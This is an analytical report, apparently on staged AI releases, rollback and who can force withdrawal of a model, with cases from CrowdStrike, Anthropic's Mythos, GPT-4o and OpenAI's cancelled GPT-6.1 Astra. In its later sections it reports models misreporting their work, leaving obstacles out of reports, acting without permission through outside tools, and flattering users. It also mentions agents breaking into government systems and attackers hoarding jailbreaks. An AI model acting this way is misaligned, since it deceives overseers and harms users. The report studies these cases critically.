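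In practice the developer doesn't know the true rate, so it has to work out which rates a trial with no cases makes unlikely. With n users and a rate of p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so if n users show no cases, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". Here the bound is 3 in 5 million, which still allows about 300 cases among 500 million users. Drug regulators rely on the same rule, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that a side effect may exist even if nobody in a trial had it.

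| Users in the first group | Chance of seeing a fault that strikes 1 in 10 million | Upper bound on cases among 500 million users after a clean trial |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0005% | 30 million |
| 50,000 | 0.5% | 30,000 |
| 5 million | 39% | 300 |
| 30 million | 95% | 50 |
| 50 million | 99% | 30 |

Whether a bound of 300 is good enough depends on how serious the fault is. Few people would delay a model's release to prevent 300 rude answers, but 300 deaths would be a disaster.

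These figures assume that the test users resemble everyone else and that the developer notices every case, and neither assumption is likely to be quite true. People who volunteer for early access are probably more skilled and enthusiastic than average, and a trial in English may miss a fault that appears only in Hindi. If the developer hears about only one case in ten, a test on 5 million users is only as informative as a test on 500,000 in which every case is noticed. The chance of detecting the fault falls to about 5%, and the upper bound rises to 3,000 cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before treating a count of zero as reassuring.

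A developer can learn more from a small trial by measuring near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability that each test prompt would produce a dangerous answer, even when the model's answer was harmless. The highest of these probabilities, p, rose with the number of prompts, n, and −log p shrank by roughly the same factor each time n grew tenfold.

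In an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 10^−6 probability of producing a bad answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. The developer would then have good reason to expect bad answers at full scale, even if it had not yet seen one.

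Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is accurate enough to give a warning but too rough to certify a model as safe. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the later ones, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's answers. Finding examples of a rare failure still takes a lot of computation. *PosteriorBench* (2026) found that no earlier training method beat simply sampling answers until the behaviour appeared and then training a model on those examples.

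### An update that lasted 78 minutes

CrowdStrike's security program Falcon watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to Windows computers around the world. One rule made Falcon try to read a 21st input value when it had only 20, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike reversed the update 78 minutes later, Cybersecurity Dive reported. By then the update had affected about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

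The reversal protected computers that hadn't yet received the rules, but it didn't repair the ones that had crashed. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers and published instructions for repairing machines by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were online.

CrowdStrike already released the Falcon program itself in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. In its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company promised to do the same for detection rules, which it had treated differently because they were meant to respond quickly to new threats. It has since introduced deployment "rings". New rules go to a small ring first, and the company collects data there before widening or reversing the release.

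Staging would have worked very well against this fault. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the computers that crashed, it would have lost at most 85,000. Even a few hundred would probably have been enough to reveal the fault, because it was so consistent and obvious. An AI model that gave every user nonsense would be just as easy to catch.

However, CrowdStrike had released four earlier sets of rules of the same type in March and April without trouble. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that none of them needed the 21st value, so none could trigger the fault. The company had trusted the July rules partly because of this clean record. A developer that updates a model every few weeks can make the same mistake if it lets a new version skip stages because the last one behaved well.

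### How Anthropic restricted its Mythos models

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that the company would not offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic instead shared it with 11 named organisations, among them Apple, Google and CrowdStrike, and with more than 40 others that maintain important software.

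This stage had a different purpose from a trial with 1% of users. Anthropic mainly wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers got models of similar ability. That may make a later release safer even if the developer learns nothing new about its own model.

Anthropic chose the first partners itself, based on how important their software was. On 2 June, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

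In October, Anthropic opened applications to a wider group. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware. Individuals can apply with a government identity document, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access allows authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Applicants need evidence such as certified testers or a professional accreditation, and each organisation can have up to 75 users.
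- Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and allows up to 25 users.

The condition for a public release was less precise. Anthropic said in April that it first needed safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and that it would test them on a less dangerous Opus model. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built strong enough safeguards and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. It released Fable 5 a week later. The safeguards were presumably in their final tests on 2 June, but Anthropic had set no measurable standard for them in these announcements, so outsiders couldn't tell what evidence had changed its mind.

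Anthropic has also found a way to widen access without letting more people question the model directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes changes under which Mythos 5 can scan a business customer's code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask the model for an attack. This exposes much less of the model than a chat window does, but it helps only with tasks that someone has designed in advance.

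### Did the limited release help?

In a progress report on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Independent security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of the serious flaws Mythos reported in open-source software. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

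Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and organisations that maintain open-source projects, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found the small number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic had already said that publishing a flaw before it was repaired would help attackers, and that most of the usual 90-day period for repairs had yet to pass.

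Better evidence came in November from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which used public records to compare firms that had early access with Chinese and Russian firms that Anthropic's rules exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The number of these flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure stayed the same, so the share exploited fell only because disclosures rose. The study is therefore good evidence that the extra disclosures did no visible harm, and weaker evidence that they prevented attacks.

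Mosk also points out that Anthropic chose the firms, that they were unusual to begin with, and that public records don't show whether users installed the repairs. Installation matters because attackers can use a published repair to find the flaw it fixes. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. A head start for software companies does little to protect a hospital that takes a month to install updates.

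Unauthorised users can also gain access to a restricted release. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that an unauthorised group had been using Mythos Preview since its release, though not for cyberattacks.

### Who decides who gets in

A private company had chosen the partners, who gained an advantage over everyone else. The Decoder quotes criticism from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Bengio was concerned that technology companies, rather than regulators, were deciding how to handle such risks. Europe had little say at first. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) did not report until 1 June that the European Union's cybersecurity agency would get access.

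Independent researchers, who look for flaws in other companies' software and earn rewards for reporting them, were also left out of the first stage. Mosk found that those who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch. They reported about two and a half times as many in other companies' software, so their work moved to code that Mythos hadn't reached. This shift may have been useful for the public, but the researchers had no choice about it.

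OpenAI has relied more on general rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes a policy of objective criteria and identity checks. Tarre's *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (2026) reports that OpenAI was opening the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In August, OpenAI delayed its Astra model after tests showed critical hacking abilities, and instead gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of an existing model (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026).

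Giving more users early access is fairer to small firms and independent researchers, but riskier. If each approved user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious or losing their account to someone malicious, the chance of at least one such case is about 0.5% with 50 users and 39% with 5,000.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral third party should choose who gets early access. That party might pick a wider range of users, who would reveal more kinds of problems. Outside auditors could also criticise the model without fearing that its developer would cut them off. But governments are not necessarily neutral. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* notes concerns that officials could use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies as well as to protect the public.

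### Faults that a small first group won't reveal

The rule of three applies only if people behave the same way during a trial as they do afterwards, but an attacker may wait. Someone who finds a jailbreak during the trial can keep it secret until the model is open to everyone and the developer has more traffic to watch. If attackers do this, the trial shows no misuse, however many of them took part.

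Vetted partners are even less like the people a developer worries about. Amazon had access to Mythos for two months before its researchers found the weakness in Fable 5 that led to the June suspension. The partners had been doing defensive work with models that had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic learned little from them about whether Fable's classifiers would hold, which only attacks on those classifiers could show.

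Adding users also doesn't make slow harms, such as a decline in students' writing, appear sooner. A developer that wants to learn about them has to limit the release to a few users for a long time, while everyone else goes without the model.

A trial has one advantage over a full release. If the developer chooses the first users at random, it can compare them with everyone who doesn't have the model yet, and after a full release there is no such group. Suppose 100 people in a million would normally suffer a serious mental health crisis in a month, and the model raises this to 110. Among 5 million test users, that means about 550 cases instead of 500, a difference just large enough to stand out from chance. But the developer would need to look for these crises and have a way to learn about them. OpenAI, for example, missed GPT-4o's flattery because its A/B test compared users' approval.

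Staged release helps least against a catastrophe that a single user could cause. Suppose exactly one of 500 million users would succeed in using a model to start a pandemic. A trial with a random 1% of users has a 99% chance of leaving that person out, in which case the developer sees nothing wrong and opens the model to everyone. If the trial includes that person, the pandemic may be the first sign of the problem.

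Vetting can keep such a person out only while the restriction lasts. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest Mythos model is still available only to vetted organisations, while the public gets Fable 5.2. Refusing some people access and blocking dangerous answers for the rest provide the protection here, and both are ordinary precautions. If Anthropic removed Fable's safeguards after a year without incidents among its partners, that year would be almost no evidence of what the public would do with the model.

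## Will a developer use the power when it should?

A developer that can withdraw a model may still choose to keep it. In the two-period example, the developer learns whether the model is safe and withdraws an unsafe one at once. A real developer rarely gets such clear evidence. It also loses money by withdrawing the model and bears only part of the harm if it waits.

### What a developer loses by withdrawing a model

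The most obvious loss from withdrawing a model is revenue. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. If a withdrawal led 100,000 subscribers to cancel, OpenAI would lose $2 million a month until they came back. Business customers may react more strongly, because they have built software on the model and may decide never to depend on a single supplier again.

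Withdrawal is also a public admission that the developer released something faulty. US federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair as proof of fault, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. That rule may give lawyers less reason to advise against such an admission.

Withdrawing a model also helps competitors. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September 2026 and said it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. A developer with such a lead would lose it immediately by withdrawing its best model. OpenAI's April 2025 safety policy even allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, although it would have to disclose this publicly.

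Keeping a faulty model in service can also hurt the developer through lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity. These risks easily outweighed the reasons to keep the unpopular GPT-4o update, which OpenAI rolled back in April 2025. That rollback is little evidence of what a company would do if the faulty model were popular and had no good substitute.

The two-period example can show how far a developer's interests may differ from everyone else's. Suppose the first period is over and the chance that the model is unsafe is now p. Keeping it for the second period is worth 10(1 − p) − 40p to society, which is negative if p is above 20%. Suppose also that the developer collects all the benefit but bears only half the harm, and that withdrawal costs it 5 units in lost customers and reputation. It then prefers to withdraw only if

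10(1 − p) − 20p < −5

or in other words if p is above 50%. Between 20% and 50%, the developer keeps a model that society would be better off without, even if it reads the evidence correctly.

### Why ambiguous evidence leads to delay

Evidence of a fault usually accumulates gradually. Suppose a developer released a model with a 10% chance that it was unsafe. The developer then sees a warning sign, such as a cluster of odd complaints, that is three times as common with unsafe models as with safe ones. The odds that the model is unsafe rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or a 25% chance. A second, equally strong and independent sign raises the chance to 50%, and a third to 75%.

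Society would want the model withdrawn after the first sign. The developer in the example is undecided after the second and acts only after the third. If the signs come a month apart, the model stays in use for two extra months.

Staff who want to keep the model can also find an innocent explanation for each warning sign, as Merck did when it suggested that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. Withdrawing the model costs the company money immediately, while the harm from keeping it is uncertain and mostly happens to other people. An executive who withdraws a model will have to explain the lost sales, and may never be able to prove that the model was dangerous, even if the withdrawal prevented harm.

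Doubt can be justified, however. Anthropic kept Fable 5 available until the export-control order arrived, and its later tests suggested that the reported technique gave attackers little new help. It is therefore hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer has good reasons for waiting or just wants to keep selling.

### GPT-4o's removal and return

GPT-4o's later history is a partial test of whether OpenAI is willing to withdraw a popular model. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT as each account got the new model. Willison pointed out that users had no notice period.

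Altman reversed the decision the next day. He said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to offer older models (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) describes a Reddit question-and-answer session that quickly filled with complaints. By 12 August, GPT-4o was back in the menu by default for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He later admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

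OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to make way for a newer product, so customers did not overturn a safety decision when they got it back. But the company had known since April that the model flattered people, and GPT-5 did so less. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*, Altman wrote that week that users' attachment to particular models made him uneasy. OpenAI restored the model anyway, but only for paying customers.

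OpenAI had a reasonable case for bringing GPT-4o back. It says that some subscribers needed more time to move creative work to another model, and that they liked GPT-4o's warmth. Many of them had presumably come to no harm. But the protests show a problem with relying on withdrawal. People who love a model notice its absence immediately and complain, while people it harms may not realize they have been harmed, so the developer hears much more from the first group.

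OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Only paying customers could choose GPT-4o, so if that figure covers all ChatGPT users, it understates the model's popularity among those who had the choice. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying customers.

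The retirement was also incomplete. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside their custom chatbots until 3 April, and software developers could still use it through the API.

OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because its newer models had better personalities and few people still used the old one. It didn't mention flattery or the lawsuits that families had been filing over the model since August. OpenAI had first removed GPT-4o in 2025, which upset many paying customers, and restored it about a day later. When it removed the model again six months later, in 2026, few customers still chose it, and the removal was permanent. This is one model at one company, but it suggests that a developer's decision to withdraw a model depends a great deal on what it would lose by doing so.

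### Does the power to patch lead to less testing?

Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of any loss. A driver with generous insurance, for example, may park in a worse neighbourhood. Critics of the rollback argument can say that developers face a similar temptation, because a developer that expects to repair a model after release has less reason to test it beforehand.

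Testing somewhat less would be efficient, because a perfect test of the model with a 10% risk was worth half as much before a reversible release as before a permanent one. Moral hazard arises when the developer skips tests that society would still want.

Suppose the test costs 3 and the developer bears half the harm. Before a permanent release, the test saves the developer 0.1 × 20 × 2 = 4, so the developer runs it. Before a reversible release, the test saves the developer only 2, so the developer skips it, although it is still worth 4 to society. The power to withdraw the model therefore makes the developer's decision worse. If the developer then takes three periods to withdraw an unsafe model because it dislikes the cost of withdrawal, the test would have been worth 12.

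Software companies have had this choice for decades. *Sell First, Fix Later*, a 2006 paper by Ashish Arora, Jonathan Caulkins and Rahul Telang, models a company that can patch its product after release. They found that because writing a patch costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a million, a company with a larger market has more reason to release a product early, with more bugs, and fix it later. An AI developer with hundreds of millions of users is in much the same position, and it doesn't have to persuade them to install the patch.

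AI developers' own accounts provide weaker evidence. Altman said that the reason for releasing unfinished tools early was to learn from their use. On the day GPT-5 launched, the component that chooses which model answers each question broke for part of the day, and Altman said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI repaired it while customers were using it, which shows that the company can fix a product after launch, but not that it tested less because it could. OpenAI's post-mortem on the April 2025 update also contains no sign that the company overruled its testers because it could roll back quickly.

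Defenders of developers reply that liability and reputation encourage developers to prevent and fix faults. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes would buy the test in the example, because the test would save it 4 and cost 3. Buyers can punish faults too. Telang and Sunil Wattal found in 2007 that a software company lost about 0.6% of its market value on average when someone announced a vulnerability in its product. Publicity also speeds up repairs. Another study by Arora, Telang and colleagues found that, at any given time, a company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch once the vulnerability was public.

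Keeping control of a product can increase a company's liability. The European Union's new product liability rules, which cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. A manufacturer that keeps control of its software after sale can be liable for a defect that appears later, including one a safety update would have prevented. An API-served model stays under its developer's control, so the developer may be responsible for faults that the publisher of an open-weight model could blame on whoever modified it.

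These pressures can be slow, however. A mother whose 14-year-old had died sued the chatbot company Character.AI about a year before it announced, in October 2025, that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. Liability is also a weak deterrent for catastrophes and for injuries whose cause is hard to prove, and a fault damages a developer's reputation only if people hear about it. Moral hazard is therefore likely to be weakest for obvious faults, which developers have good commercial reasons to avoid, and strongest for hidden or catastrophic ones.

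### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model that it could have withdrawn later. The model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, in October. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, one day before its annual developer conference.

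*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the new model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

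Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had presented progress on the second problem as a strength of GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* described as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". Neither of the newspapers that first reported her comments gave a new release date, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). OpenAI planned to work on the safety of later, more capable models instead.

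The ability to roll back a model would be a better reason to release it if users could quickly expose any serious fault, but they are unlikely to notice one that the model's own reports hide. Suppose an agent asked to rename a company's files also deletes some of them, then reports only the renaming. The company has no reason to complain until somebody needs a missing file, and by then the agent may have done the same to many other customers.

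This is good evidence that a developer with the power to roll back a model may still apply strict precautions before release. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would withdraw a model with the same faults from millions of customers. Nobody outside the company depended on GPT-6.1 Astra, and GPT-6 Astra remained on sale, so customers missed out on an improvement but lost nothing they were already using. When OpenAI took GPT-4o away from people who were using it, the company restored access within days. A company will probably find it harder to make a difficult decision about a model after release than before.

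Outside pressure may also have made the cancellation easier. Less than a week earlier, the public had learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Australian government systems. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) places the decision within a wider industry push to slow the development of autonomous systems. When OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August, it also paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says that delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risks.

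The next Astra model, GPT-6.2, came out on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that outside testers got access three weeks before launch. With OpenAI's separate biology classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so OpenAI was repairing a second layer of protection that few customers would have noticed.

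OpenAI had not fully solved the reporting problem in the new model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. These omissions may be much milder than GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty. But outsiders can't test the cancelled model, so they can't tell how far its successor exceeds the standard for release, or whether that standard changed.

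Critics welcomed the cancellation but objected that OpenAI alone had made the decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight and a way to find out how companies reach such decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted enforceable, government-led rules. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it "peculiar" that people were debating the decision at all, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

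Senator Chris Van Hollen made a similar complaint in a post reproduced in *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (lamplighter, 2026), writing that without mandatory safety and testing standards, "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing". He had earlier asked OpenAI to reconsider releasing GPT-6 Astra, but it released the model anyway. An outside body would not lose subscribers by deciding against a model, though it could also make mistakes and would need access to the company's tests to decide well.

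### Who else can force a correction?

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to order a withdrawal. The EU AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

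This power has limits. It covers only the EU market, so a developer could withdraw a model in France and keep selling it in the United States. Models on the market before 2 August 2025, such as GPT-4o, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Before using the power, the Commission also has to gather evidence and may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which could take much longer than a rollback.

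Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay. For companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, the deadline for a first report ranges from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The deadline is counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement, so slow detection also delays the report.

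National regulators can act faster under other laws. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. It restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy information and age checks. The authority was enforcing privacy law, so it could not have used that power against a model just because the model gave dangerous advice.

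California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from large developers, but the law doesn't let officials order a developer to withdraw a model.

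SB 53 also defines critical incidents narrowly. They include deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or from a developer losing control of a model. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its own developer counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. GPT-4o's flattery would not have qualified, and the dishonesty that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra probably wouldn't have either. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

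The US government did force Fable 5 offline in June 2026, but it used export controls, which were not designed for recalling faulty products.

Courts can order a company to stop offering a product, but usually only after a long case. To get an order before trial, a plaintiff in a US federal court generally has to show that they will probably win, that they will suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the order would be fair and in the public interest. Someone a chatbot has already injured may have a strong claim for compensation but struggle to prove that they personally face further harm. The California lawsuits over GPT-4o were still at an early stage when OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT.

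American product liability law also limits liability for failing to recall a product. Under the American Law Institute's influential 1998 summary of that law, a seller is liable only if a government order required the recall, or if the seller started one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. This rule was written for goods that had already left the seller's hands. A plaintiff could argue that a developer supplies an API-served model anew with every answer, so continuing to serve it after learning of a fault is new negligence.
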